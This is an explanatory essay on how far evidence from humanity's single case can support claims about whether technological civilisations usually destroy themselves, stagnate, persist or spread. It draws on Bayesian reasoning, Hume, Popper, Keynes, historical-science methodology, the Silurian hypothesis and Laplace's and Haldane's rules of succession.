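# Reasoning from a sample of one about the long-run fate of civilisations

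## What does it mean to reason about civilisations from one case?

Humanity is the only technological civilisation that anyone has observed, and its history is not finished. Yet astronomers, philosophers and people who study catastrophic risks make general claims about what happens to such civilisations over thousands or millions of years. Whether those claims deserve belief is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence. In this report, a *civilisation* is the whole technological society of a planet. States, empires and peoples, such as the Roman Empire or the people of Easter Island, are *societies*, and the Earth has had many of them. A civilisation's *long-run fate* is whether it ends, stagnates, persists or spreads over thousands of years or more.

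The claim that technological civilisations usually destroy themselves goes back at least to 1961, when the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that scientific and technical progress would end in destruction and biological degeneration. In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020), which simulates the rise of intelligent life across the Milky Way, the researchers recount this history and concede that no evidence explicitly suggests that intelligent life will annihilate itself. They still include self-annihilation in the simulation, as a fixed probability in each million-year step, and don't try to estimate that probability. Because they assume it, the simulation's results can't be evidence for it.

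The claim that civilisations usually destroy themselves is about proportions, so the obvious test is to find a few hundred civilisations old enough to have met their fates and count how many destroyed themselves. A single ruined planet would be much weaker evidence. It would be an *existence proof*, a real case showing that something can happen, but it wouldn't show whether this happens to one civilisation in two or one in a million. Astronomers currently have neither kind of evidence.

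The rival claims are in the same position:

- **Stagnation.** Civilisations may stop developing, and *SETI's blind spot* (2026), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mentions that they might do so deliberately, for cultural, political or environmental reasons.
- **Long survival.** The argument in *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) is that humanity is the first species on Earth able to prevent its own extinction with technology, for instance by diverting asteroids, so the Earth's past may be a poor guide.
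- **Expansion.** Some civilisations may spread through their galaxies, since it is hard to imagine, according to *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, that all but one in a billion fail first.
- **Collapse and recovery.** *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) adds a mixed case, in which civilisations fall and rise again and are detectable only now and then.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate how short-lived civilisations might be. They assume that there are a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about five billion years, and that every one of them produces a technological civilisation once. Because nobody has made contact with us, they also assume that no more than one civilisation exists at a time on average. Civilisations can then last at most 5,000 years, which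 is five billion divided by a million. If only one such planet in a hundred produces a civilisation, the limit rises to 500,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their result is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. They mention self-destruction only as one possible reason for a short life.

### One planet, and no ending yet

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, start from the fact that Earth is the only planet known to have life and the only one known to have technology on a global scale, which leaves a sample of one. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, add that nobody knows the lifetime of even that one civilisation, only that it must exceed its present age. Estimating how long civilisations last is therefore like estimating human life expectancy from one person who is still alive.

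Even the current age of our civilisation is debatable. Humanity has sent out radio signals for about a hundred years, but a distant observer with good enough instruments might have detected its settlements or polluted air before that.

People can easily draw opposite conclusions from our one case. Kipping and colleagues mention pessimists, who look at past societies and expect civilisations to last a few hundred years, and optimists, who think that civilisations like ours will soon pass a critical point and may then last for billions of years. These expectations differ by a factor of several million, and observations so far are compatible with both.

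### The tools, and what "weak evidence" means

Much of the reasoning in this area is Bayesian, which means that it treats probabilities as degrees of belief and has a rule for changing them. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking an observation into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule connecting them, in the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it, is a multiplication:

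$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose someone starts with prior odds of 1:1 that civilisations usually destroy themselves, and then learns something that is 1.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 1.1:1, which is a probability of 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent. If that factor, called the likelihood ratio, were 20, the odds would be 20:1 and the probability about 95 per cent. An observation is weak evidence for a claim when its likelihood ratio is only a little above 1. Statisticians commonly treat ratios below about 3 as hardly worth a mention and ratios above 20 as strong.

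Evidence with a ratio as low as 1.1 does occur in this subject. Kipping and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the risk of a civilisation ending is the same every year. On that assumption, the chance of reaching humanity's present age is about 90 per cent if the average civilisation lasts ten times that long, and 99.9 per cent if it lasts a thousand times that long. Humanity's survival to date therefore favours the longer average by a ratio of 1.1. It would take 31 or 32 independent observations of that strength to match one with a ratio of 20, and these are hard to get on a single planet.

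When evidence is this weak, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the prior was chosen. Bayesians disagree about how to choose it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This disagreement often matters little when data are plentiful, but here there is very little data.

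People often base their priors on frequencies, and a frequency requires a *reference class*, the set of cases to which one takes the case in question to belong. The choice of reference class can change an estimate greatly. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) considers the fraction of civilisations that become technological. Comparing human societies gives a figure of roughly one in a thousand. But because planets may differ from each other far more than human societies do, the paper offers another comparison, with the 8.2 million living species on Earth. One technological species among those gives a figure of about one in eight million, which is smaller by a factor of more than 8,000.

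The last tool is a warning about *observation selection effects*, which are distortions that arise because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives the basic case, which is that we can only observe the universe from a place where intelligent life has already emerged. Similarly, any civilisation that checks its own record will find that it has survived so far, however likely civilisations are to die out. How much this should reduce the weight of humanity's survival as evidence is still disputed, and the ratio of 1.1 above does not adjust for it.

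### Weak support, low probability and evidence against

Self-destruction may be likely even if the evidence for it is weak, and weak evidence for it is not evidence that civilisations survive. Philosophers of science distinguish how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, from how much the evidence changed that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of confirmation uses the example of a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in a thousand and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 20, a positive result is strong evidence of disease, but the probability that the patient has it is still only about 2 per cent.

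Evidence against a claim can also leave a theorist confident that the claim is true. If a theorist starts out 95 per cent sure that civilisations usually destroy themselves, and then learns something half as probable on that view as on its rival, the theorist should still be about 90 per cent sure.

So the concession that nothing explicitly suggests self-annihilation does not change its prior probability. An argument for survival needs an observation that is more likely if civilisations last than if they don't. For arguments on either side, an observation can raise the probability of a claim only if its absence would have lowered it. A writer who treats the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as evidence that civilisations are fragile has to accept that a Cold War without near misses would have been perhaps weak evidence of the opposite.

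### Keynes on weight

Two people can both say "50 per cent" and be in very different positions. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), made the point with balls in an urn. In one case we know that the urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers. In the other we do not know the proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half either way, but Keynes held that the argument for one half has more *weight* when we know the proportions, because it rests on more relevant evidence. Weight, in his metaphor, measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference. New relevant evidence may push a probability up or down, but it always adds weight. (The statistician I. J. Good later used "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which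 is a different thing.)

The same example works with planets instead of balls. An astronomer who had examined a thousand finished civilisations and found that 500 had destroyed themselves would put the probability of self-destruction at 50 per cent. So might someone who had no idea and split the difference. One more case should hardly change the astronomer's estimate, but it should change the other person's a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports that those who want to keep single-number probabilities say this resilience reflects the weight of the evidence. Others, including the philosopher James Joyce, would represent the uninformed belief by a range of probabilities, in the extreme case everything from 0 to 1.

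Neither proposal fully captures weight. The width of the range is a poor measure of weight because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave a wide range even when there is plenty of evidence. Resilience does not by itself explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the urn with the known contents.

Keynes was unsure how much this mattered. He struggled to think of a clear example in which weight ought to affect a decision, and he saw no principle for when to stop gathering evidence and act. But according to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he returned to the idea in a footnote to his *General Theory*, where he refers readers to his old chapter on weight and explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable". The fate of civilisations is very uncertain in this sense, because any probability one gives to self-destruction,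 high or low, rests on little evidence.

### Untested and untestable

People who call a claim about civilisations untestable may mean that nobody has tested it yet, that nobody can test it with the time and instruments available, or that no observation could ever bear on it.

Nobody has yet tested whether any nearby planet has heavy industry now. NASA plans to launch the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope, in the 2040s and use it to image at least 25 potentially habitable planets. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now as stand-ins for other civilisations. They found that in up to eight of them, the telescope could detect raised levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together, a sign of combustion and industry. In two scenarios the air is the same as it was before farming, so a spectrum with no signs of industry would not prove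 that a planet has no civilisation. All ten scenarios assume that humanity has not gone extinct, so they are useful for finding living civilisations but not much help in estimating how often civilisations die.

The claim that most civilisations destroy themselves cannot yet be tested in practice, though it does have observable consequences. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) describes what they might be. The gamma-ray flash from a war fought with the Earth's whole nuclear arsenal would be far too faint to see from another star; the explosions would need to release at least a billion times more energy to be visible. Other traces of such a war, such as glowing ionised air, would fade within about five years. An engineered plague would leave a chemical trace for one to thirty years, and industrial pollution would leave one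 for ten to 100,000 years.

These periods are short on astronomical timescales. If a war happened at an unknown time in the past million years, the chance that a five-year trace is still there is five in a million. A sighting would also be ambiguous, because an asteroid impact fills the air with dust too. Stevens and colleagues would therefore want several independent signs in quick succession before concluding that there had been a war.

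Long lifetimes would matter less if we could observe more civilisations. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) compares the problem to botany. A botanist can't follow one tree for 5,000 years, but can work out the species' life cycle by looking at many trees, from seeds to the very old. With one civilisation we can only wait, and according to the same review, human patience limits us to years or decades of data.

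Few claims about civilisations are untestable in principle. Stevens and colleagues mention the proposal that the universe is a simulation containing exactly one civilisation, and remark that such ideas are difficult to consider scientifically. If the simulation is flawless, its inhabitants see exactly what they would see if they were alone in an ordinary universe. Every possible observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses, so no evidence can move anyone from their prior. If the simulation had flaws that its inhabitants could find, the proposal would be testable, and the strongest objection of this kind would be that nobody has found any such flaws.

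## Can anything be inferred about something that has happened only once?

The classic argument that a single case can teach us nothing is about the universe. In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, a character named Cleanthes argues that the world is like a machine, that machines come from minds, and that the world therefore probably comes from something like a mind. Philo, the sceptic, replies in Part II that nobody can learn this from experience. If Philo is right, the same objection undermines most claims about the fate of civilisations.

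### Blood, sap and worlds

Philo begins with inferences that nobody doubts. We have seen stones fall and fires burn thousands of times, so we know what the next stone or fire will do. The evidence gets weaker as the new case becomes less like the old ones. Having found that blood circulates in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others, but finding that it circulates in frogs and fishes gives us only a strong presumption that it circulates in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is weaker still, and Philo adds that more accurate experiments showed that people who drew it hastily were wrong.

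Philo thinks that the universe is too unlike a house or a ship for us to infer a builder. He also doubts that a part can teach us about the whole, since watching a hair grow tells us nothing about how a person comes into being. Finally, he accepts that we can infer one kind of thing from another when the two have always gone together, but he can't see how this would work for objects that are "single, individual, without parallel, or specific resemblance". He thinks we would need to have seen worlds begin to learn from experience how they do.

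The argument applies almost unchanged to civilisations. To learn from experience that nuclear weapons lead to self-destruction, we would need to have seen what became of civilisations that acquired them. We have seen only one acquire them, and we don't yet know its fate. Philo even mentions other planets, saying that nature works in so many different ways on this small globe that we have no good reason to expect their inhabitants to have anything like human reason.

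Cleanthes answers that a quibbler could make the same complaint about Copernicus, by asking whether anyone has seen other earths move. Philo interrupts to say that we have. The Moon and Venus are other earths, and we can see them turn, just as we can see moons going round Jupiter and Saturn. Astronomers could apply conclusions about the Earth or the Moon to the other only after Galileo had shown, point by point, that the two are alike. Both are round, dark where the Sun doesn't light them, and uneven on the surface.

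This exchange makes Philo's demand more reasonable than it first sounds. He will accept cases that aren't exact copies if someone shows they are alike in the ways that matter. For civilisations, the obvious cases to compare are fallen human societies, but nobody has yet shown the relevant likeness, as Galileo did between the Moon and the Earth.

In Part III Cleanthes tries a different example. Suppose a voice from the clouds spoke to every nation at the same moment, each in its own language, and what it said made sense. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet everyone would conclude that an intelligent being was speaking. This seems right, but we could draw that conclusion only because we have a lot of experience of speech and what produces it.

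### Laws for the parts

Philo's argument may also prove too much. *Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* (1992) points out that it applies to any theory of the origin of the universe, including a purely materialistic one. If the argument were sound, it would undermine modern cosmology as much as Cleanthes's theology.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, concluded that Hume had misunderstood how science works. Scientists often infer the existence of kinds of things that nobody has observed. Billiard balls moving in a container press on its walls, and gases press on their containers too, so physicists inferred that gases consist of tiny moving particles. Such inferences can go wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels through an elastic solid, the ether, but had to give it so many peculiar properties that the case for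 it became very weak.

Swinburne replies that whether something is unique depends on how it is described. The universe is the only universe, but it is also, like the solar system, a number of material bodies in empty space. Everything is unique under some descriptions and not under others. Cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe, and anthropologists do the same about the origins of the human race, though there is only one of each.

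Swinburne is right that uniqueness alone can't block an inference. My neighbour's kettle may be the only one with its particular dent, but we can still infer that it will boil water. Some description will always group a single case with others, but those others don't necessarily share the feature we want to know about. Our civilisation is one of many things that use energy, so thermodynamics applies to it, but we can't use thermodynamics to predict whether it will fight a nuclear war. It is also one of many groups of people with governments and armies. That description is relevant to war, but the other groups were much smaller and had neighbours who could outlast them. So even if we accept Swinburne's reply, we still have to choose a reference class.

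According to *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016), cosmology succeeds with only one universe to study because it needs laws for the universe's parts, such as matter and light, rather than laws whose instances are whole universes. Physicists can test the laws for these parts repeatedly. Geologists similarly have only one Earth but many rocks to study.

Cosmologists have a second advantage because light from distant places set out long ago, so telescopes show the universe as it was at earlier stages. *What kind of science is cosmology?* (2009) gives the example of the steady-state theory, according to which the universe looks much the same at all times. Astronomers could test this theory because they can observe the past. We cannot observe later stages of our civilisation.

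In cosmology, people disagree about whether probabilities make sense for a single case. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* calls probability problematic when there is only one object and nothing to compare it with, and adds that Bayesian results then depend on the prior. *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* defends such probabilities when they are very close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all come up heads is about one in a million, so if someone tosses 20 coins and gets all heads, we have good reason to doubt that the coins are fair, even without repeating the experiment.

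The defence is sound, but it helps only with bold theories. Suppose a theory implied that a civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting eighty years after its first nuclear weapon. Humanity has lasted that long, which would count heavily against the theory (leaving aside, for now, that we had to survive in order to check). The claim that civilisations usually destroy themselves is much more cautious, because it is compatible with our surviving for eighty years or even permanently.

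### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument about history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the main passages. Popper grants that the evolution of life, and of any human society, obeys many causal laws, such as those of mechanics and heredity. But he argues that each is a "unique historical process", so a description of it is a singular statement, meaning a statement about one particular course of events, and not a law. One instance might suggest a law, and that law might happen to be true, but scientists have to test it on new instances before taking it seriously, which they can't do if they only ever observe one process. However carefully we watch a single caterpillar, Popper says, we won't be able to predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

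Anyone who has seen other caterpillars can easily predict that one will become a butterfly. This matters for civilisations because Popper was attacking supposed laws of human history, and there is only one human history. But if there are other civilisations in the galaxy, a claim about what usually happens to them has many instances, even though we haven't seen them. Popper's argument allows that there is a truth about how civilisations usually end and that someone could discover it, but not by watching our own more closely.

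Many forecasts about civilisation extend a trend, such as the growth of energy use or of the destructive power of weapons, rather than rely on a law. Popper explains the difference between trends and laws with the example of a thread that breaks. To explain the break, we need both a law, such as that all threads of this structure break under more than one pound, and initial conditions, here that the thread had this structure and someone hung two pounds on it. A trend continues only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, but we would hardly expect it to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. Popper thought the central mistake of historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development, was to treat trends as if they needed no conditions.

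Extrapolating a trend over such long periods can go badly wrong. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 per cent a year for a thousand years, it would be about 400 million times as large as it is now, or tens of thousands of times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is physically impossible on this planet, but we can't infer from physics whether growth will end in a collapse, a comfortable plateau or a move into space.

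Astronomers make unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent. Empty space separates it from other systems, and it keeps doing the same things. Human societies keep changing and mostly don't repeat themselves.

Popper also had an argument based on the growth of knowledge. What people discover affects the course of history, and nobody can predict scientifically what they themselves will discover later, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage from Popper's 1957 preface in which he says that this argument doesn't refute every kind of social prediction. For example, an economist can still predict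 what will happen under certain conditions.

For the long-run fate of civilisations, though, future discoveries are likely to matter a great deal. Someone listing the threats to humanity in 1900 couldn't have included nuclear weapons, or the possibility of diverting an asteroid. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing what will start each fire, because it has records of a great many houses. We could do the same for civilisations if we had records of enough of them, but we have a sample of one.

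According to the same encyclopedia article, the philosopher Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper fails to show that there can't be laws of social development or that we can't know them. This objection is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to forecast the fate of civilisations today, because they would need to have such a law and to have tested it.

### Traces of single events

Geologists and palaeontologists often reach firm conclusions about events that happened only once. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) explains in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* that because they can't repeat the event in a laboratory, they think of several rival explanations and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others do.

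Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found that the thin layer of rock marking the end of the dinosaurs' age contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, when 0.3 would be normal. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put it there. Four years later, researchers reported large amounts of shocked quartz in the same layer. Geologists knew of such quartz only from impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, so the discovery persuaded most of them that an asteroid had hit the Earth.

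The impact might still not have killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish an extinction that took a few years from one that took up to 500,000. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, describes the palaeontologist Peter Ward's study of ammonites, shelled sea creatures that vanished at about the same time as the dinosaurs. On the Spanish coast, the last ammonites lay ten metres below the boundary layer, which suggested that they had died out long before the impact. A short way up the coast, in France, Ward found plenty of them within a metre of it.

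To explain why single events in the past leave so much evidence, Cleland draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters, and a few pieces are enough to show what happened. To hide the accident, someone would have to remove every trace separately. It is much harder to infer what an event will lead to. A short circuit may burn a house down, but only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. Someone who knew only about the short circuit couldn't tell whether there would be a fire.

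Cleland says that the present contains records of the past but not of the future. Volcanologists are confident that an enormous eruption occurred at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, but they find it much harder to say when Vesuvius will next erupt, even though they can monitor it with instruments.

Even past events can't always be explained from their traces. Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, objects that Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow from the asymmetry. An event may have left enough traces to settle what happened, but the evidence people can find may still not decide between two explanations. Cleland herself accepts that traces fade and may disappear. She discusses a Martian meteorite containing tiny magnetic crystals that look just like those some bacteria make. When she wrote, most scientists weren't convinced that living things had made the crystals,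 partly because nobody had found a second trace that was equally hard to explain without life.

### What this leaves for the future

Cosmologists and geologists can study something that happened only once because they have well-tested laws for how its parts behave, surviving traces, or both. The future of our civilisation hasn't happened yet, so it has left no traces to study.

Some laws apply to parts of civilisation's future. Physicists can work out how much sunlight a given quantity of soot would block, and epidemiologists can estimate how fast a disease with known properties would spread. These are conditional predictions in Popper's sense, and they can be very good evidence about what a particular war or plague would do. They don't cover how likely people are to start the war or release the plague. To predict civilisation's long-run fate, we would also have to know how people will behave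 over thousands of years, with technologies that nobody has invented yet.

So neither kind of support helps much in predicting our own future. We have a better chance of learning the fates of civilisations that have already ended, if there have been any, because somebody might find their traces, perhaps even on Earth.

### An earlier civilisation on Earth?

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, ask how we could tell whether another species had built an industrial civilisation on Earth millions of years ago. They strongly doubt that one did. They took the name from a 1970 episode of *Doctor Who* about intelligent reptiles who wake after a long time underground.

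"The Silurian Hypothesis" defines an industrial civilisation as one that can harness external sources of energy on a global scale. Ours is about 300 years old, which is less than a millionth of the roughly 400 million years that complex life has lived on land. An earlier industrial civilisation that lasted as long as ours has would be easy to miss.

An earlier civilisation could have existed without our finding its ruins. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface today, and very little old land surface survives. The oldest large expanse, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The movement of the Earth's crust has destroyed all ocean floor older than about 170 million years. Fossils are also rare. We have only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons, and a species that had existed for as short a time as ours might not appear in the fossil record at all.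 Schmidt and Frank conclude that there is little chance of finding objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about four million years old.

They therefore look for chemical traces, using our own civilisation as the model. Sediment of that age on the ocean floor built up at a few centimetres per thousand years at best. Three centuries of industry would come to about one centimetre, which is also the figure in *The Search for Technosignatures*. A geologist in the distant future might find these things in our layer:

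- **Carbon.** People have burned more than half a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon. It came from living things and contains relatively little of the isotope carbon-13, so the proportion of carbon-13 in the air and sea is falling.
- **Heat and fertiliser.** Global warming changes the oxygen isotopes in the shells of sea creatures, and artificial fertiliser changes the nitrogen in sediments.
- **Soil and metals.** Farming and deforestation wash more soil into rivers, and industry adds lead, chromium, gold and other metals.
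- **Fossils.** Many large mammals disappear, while rats, mice and cats turn up almost everywhere.
- **Synthetic materials.** Plastics and some industrial chemicals may last a very long time in sediment, though nobody knows how long.
- **Radioactive elements.** A large enough nuclear war would leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years, and curium-247, with a half-life of 15 million years.

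But most of this can happen without industry. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a great deal of carbon entered the air and sea, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, several metals became more abundant in the sediment, and 30 to 50 per cent of one group of seabed organisms died out. Almost all the changes that geologists have found are similar in direction and size to the ones we are causing. Volcanic activity may well explain them, since hot rock pushing into carbon-rich sediments would release carbon.

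Our own changes look much faster, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Geologists might not be able to recognise something that took only a few centuries, because burrowing animals mix the sediment and the dating methods are imprecise.

Schmidt and Frank therefore face an awkward choice of evidence. Plastic would be hard to explain without industry, but another industrial species might never have made any. Many industrial species might burn fossil fuels, but volcanoes can leave the same mark in the carbon record.

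Plutonium-244 would be more decisive, because it has no known natural source apart from exploding stars, and very little of it reaches the Earth from space. It also decays slowly enough that, by the half-life above, about 62 per cent of the plutonium from a war 56 million years ago would remain, compared with about 8 per cent of the curium. A layer of it would be strong evidence of nuclear technology, but we would learn very little from not finding one, since a civilisation may never have had a nuclear war.

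A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence when it was more likely to find whatever was there. Suppose an earlier civilisation had a 1 per cent chance of leaving something that geologists would have noticed by now. Their finding nothing then favours "no civilisation" by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. Now suppose chemists showed that plastics survive for 100 million years, and that a careful search of the right layers would find them nine times out of ten. If the search found nothing, the ratio would be 1/0.1, or 10, against a civilisation that made plastics on our scale in that period.

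This is why Schmidt and Frank first recommend research on how long industrial by-products last in ocean sediment. They also suggest re-examining the sediments from past warming episodes for odd chemicals and metals. If any turned up, researchers could search the fossil record for a species that might have been responsible. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that geologists could look for signs of large mines. This is ordinary scientific work, and it makes the claim partly testable, at least for civilisations that left detectable traces.

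People may use the hypothesis to explain whatever they like. Schmidt and Frank point out that one could fit an imaginary civilisation to any observation, and that the lack of a better explanation for an odd layer doesn't make a civilisation likely. They also speculate once themselves, though they don't offer the idea as evidence. Releases of carbon have often been followed by a loss of oxygen in the oceans, which leads to the burial of organic matter that later turns into fossil fuel. They suggest that if an early civilisation caused such a release, its downfall could have supplied the fuel for a later one.

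Finding traces of an earlier industrial civilisation on Earth would show that industry can arise twice on the same planet, and would give us a second case, one that had already ended. We might still not know how it ended. The iridium layer established that an asteroid had hit the Earth, but connecting the asteroid with the extinctions took much more work. Similarly, a layer of plutonium would be evidence of a nuclear war but wouldn't show that the war had ended the civilisation.

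Finding traces of several past civilisations would be better than finding traces of one, but they would be a biased sample. Schmidt and Frank note that a civilisation probably has to become more sustainable to last, and that the more sustainable it is, the less it leaves in the rocks. One that burned all its coal and fought a nuclear war would be much easier to find than one that lived sustainably for a million years. If geologists judged only by the civilisations they had found, they would probably overestimate the proportion that destroy themselves.

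## How much can a single observation tell, in numbers?

A single case can prove that something is possible, and it can refute a claim about all cases. Humanity's existence proves that a planet can produce a technological civilisation. We have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which refutes the claim that every civilisation destroys itself within fifty years of building them. We can learn much less from one case about proportions.

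How much less depends on how we came across the case. Imagine that astronomers find the remains of a civilisation that destroyed itself. If they had picked one dead civilisation at random, the discovery would be 500,000 times as probable if half of civilisations destroy themselves as if one in a million does. That is very strong evidence against the lower figure. But they might instead have searched the remains of ten million civilisations and told us only that they found at least one such case. The chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts, in the form that Brewer and colleagues use, is

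$$1-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the chance of success each time. With ten million attempts this is over 99.99 per cent even if $p$ is one in a million, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is practically 1. The discovery would then be an existence proof and nothing more.

### One success

The simplest estimate of a frequency assumes a random pick. Let $p$ be the proportion of civilisations that destroy themselves, and suppose we start out treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. We then pick one finished civilisation at random and find that it destroyed itself. The probability of that observation is $p$, so we multiply the flat prior by $p$ and rescale it so that the total is 1. The posterior density is $2p$, which gives

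$$P(\text{next one destroys itself})=\int_0^1 p\cdot 2p\,dp=\tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad P(p>\tfrac12)=\int_{1/2}^1 2p\,dp=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

Both probabilities were one half before the observation.

The first result is an instance of the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If all $n$ cases so far have gone the same way, the rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next one will too. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad discovered that the answer is the same for an urn containing any finite number of balls (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). So a single observation would give two thirds whether the galaxy had produced ten civilisations or ten billion.

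The number of civilisations matters a great deal for claims about all of them, though. After one case, the probability that the next $z$ cases all have the same outcome as the first is $2/(z+2)$. That is one in six for the next ten civilisations and about one in 500 for the next thousand.

Brewer and colleagues do the same calculation for a question whose answer we already know: whether Wales has more people than the United States. They imagine Alice, who has lived in a jail cell all her life. She has read that both countries exist and knows she was born in Wales, but she doesn't know how many people live in either. If she starts with a uniform prior for Wales's share of the two countries' combined population, she gives a probability of 1/2 to Wales being more populous. Taking her birth in Wales into account raises this to 3/4.

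In fact the United States has about a hundred times as many people as Wales. Someone born in Monaco could reason in the same way and conclude, also with a probability of 3/4, that Monaco has more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues don't think this discredits the method, because no method gives good answers for every possible set of data, and misleading data are improbable beforehand. This seems right. If everyone born in Wales or the United States reasoned like Alice, about 99 in 100 of them would favour the correct answer. The trouble with civilisations is that we can't look up the populations afterwards, so we wouldn't find out if we had been misled. (Alice also belongs to the population she is asking about, which can call for a correction in other problems.)

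The answer also depends on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. I have so far used two, self-destruction and everything else. If we instead allow four fates (ending, stagnating, persisting and spreading) and treat every way of dividing civilisations among them as equally likely, then after observing one civilisation that ended, the probability that the next will end is only 2/5. The probability that more than half of them end is 5/16, or about 31 per cent, compared with 75 per cent from the same observation under the two-way division.

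### Other priors for the proportion

Under Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, the probability that a law holds in every one of an unlimited number of cases is zero, and stays at zero however many cases agree with it. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested setting aside part of the prior probability for a universal law, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) describe in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*. If that part is one half, and we spread the rest evenly as before, a single case raises the probability of the law from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that the next case will agree is then 8/9, compared with 2/3 under Laplace's rule. The probability that the next thousand cases will all agree is about 67 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent.

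Haldane's rule is closer to how scientists often reason. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample will expect other samples of the same compound to melt at the same temperature. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who explained that this is reasonable because we already have extensive evidence that nature follows uniform laws. With that evidence, the first instance of something new can be as convincing as many instances would be without it.

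Chemists have examined many compounds and know that samples of the same one behave alike, but nobody has examined several civilisations and found that they share a fate. So someone who uses Haldane's prior here is assuming a good chance of a universal law, and much of their conclusion comes from that assumption.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also discuss a version with two opposite laws. For civilisations, these would be that all destroy themselves and that none do, each with a prior probability of one quarter. One case of self-destruction refutes the second law and doubles the probability of the first, so the probability that there is some universal law stays at one half. We can't learn from a first case whether civilisations are all alike, because we have nothing to compare it with.

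This table gives the probability that the next civilisation will destroy itself, before and after we learn that one randomly chosen civilisation did.

| Prior for the proportion | Before | After one case |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 67% |
| Half on "all do", the rest uniform | 75% | 89% |
| A quarter each on "all do" and "none do", the rest uniform | 50% | 83% |
| Log-uniform from one in a million to 1 | 7% | 50% |
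| Strong belief that it is rare, with an average of 1% | 1% | 2% |

A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten, so a proportion between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between a tenth and 1. People often use it when they don't know even the rough size of a number. The last row is the prior of someone as confident as if they had already studied about a hundred civilisations, so one more case hardly changes their estimate. The final answers in the table range from 2 to 89 per cent.

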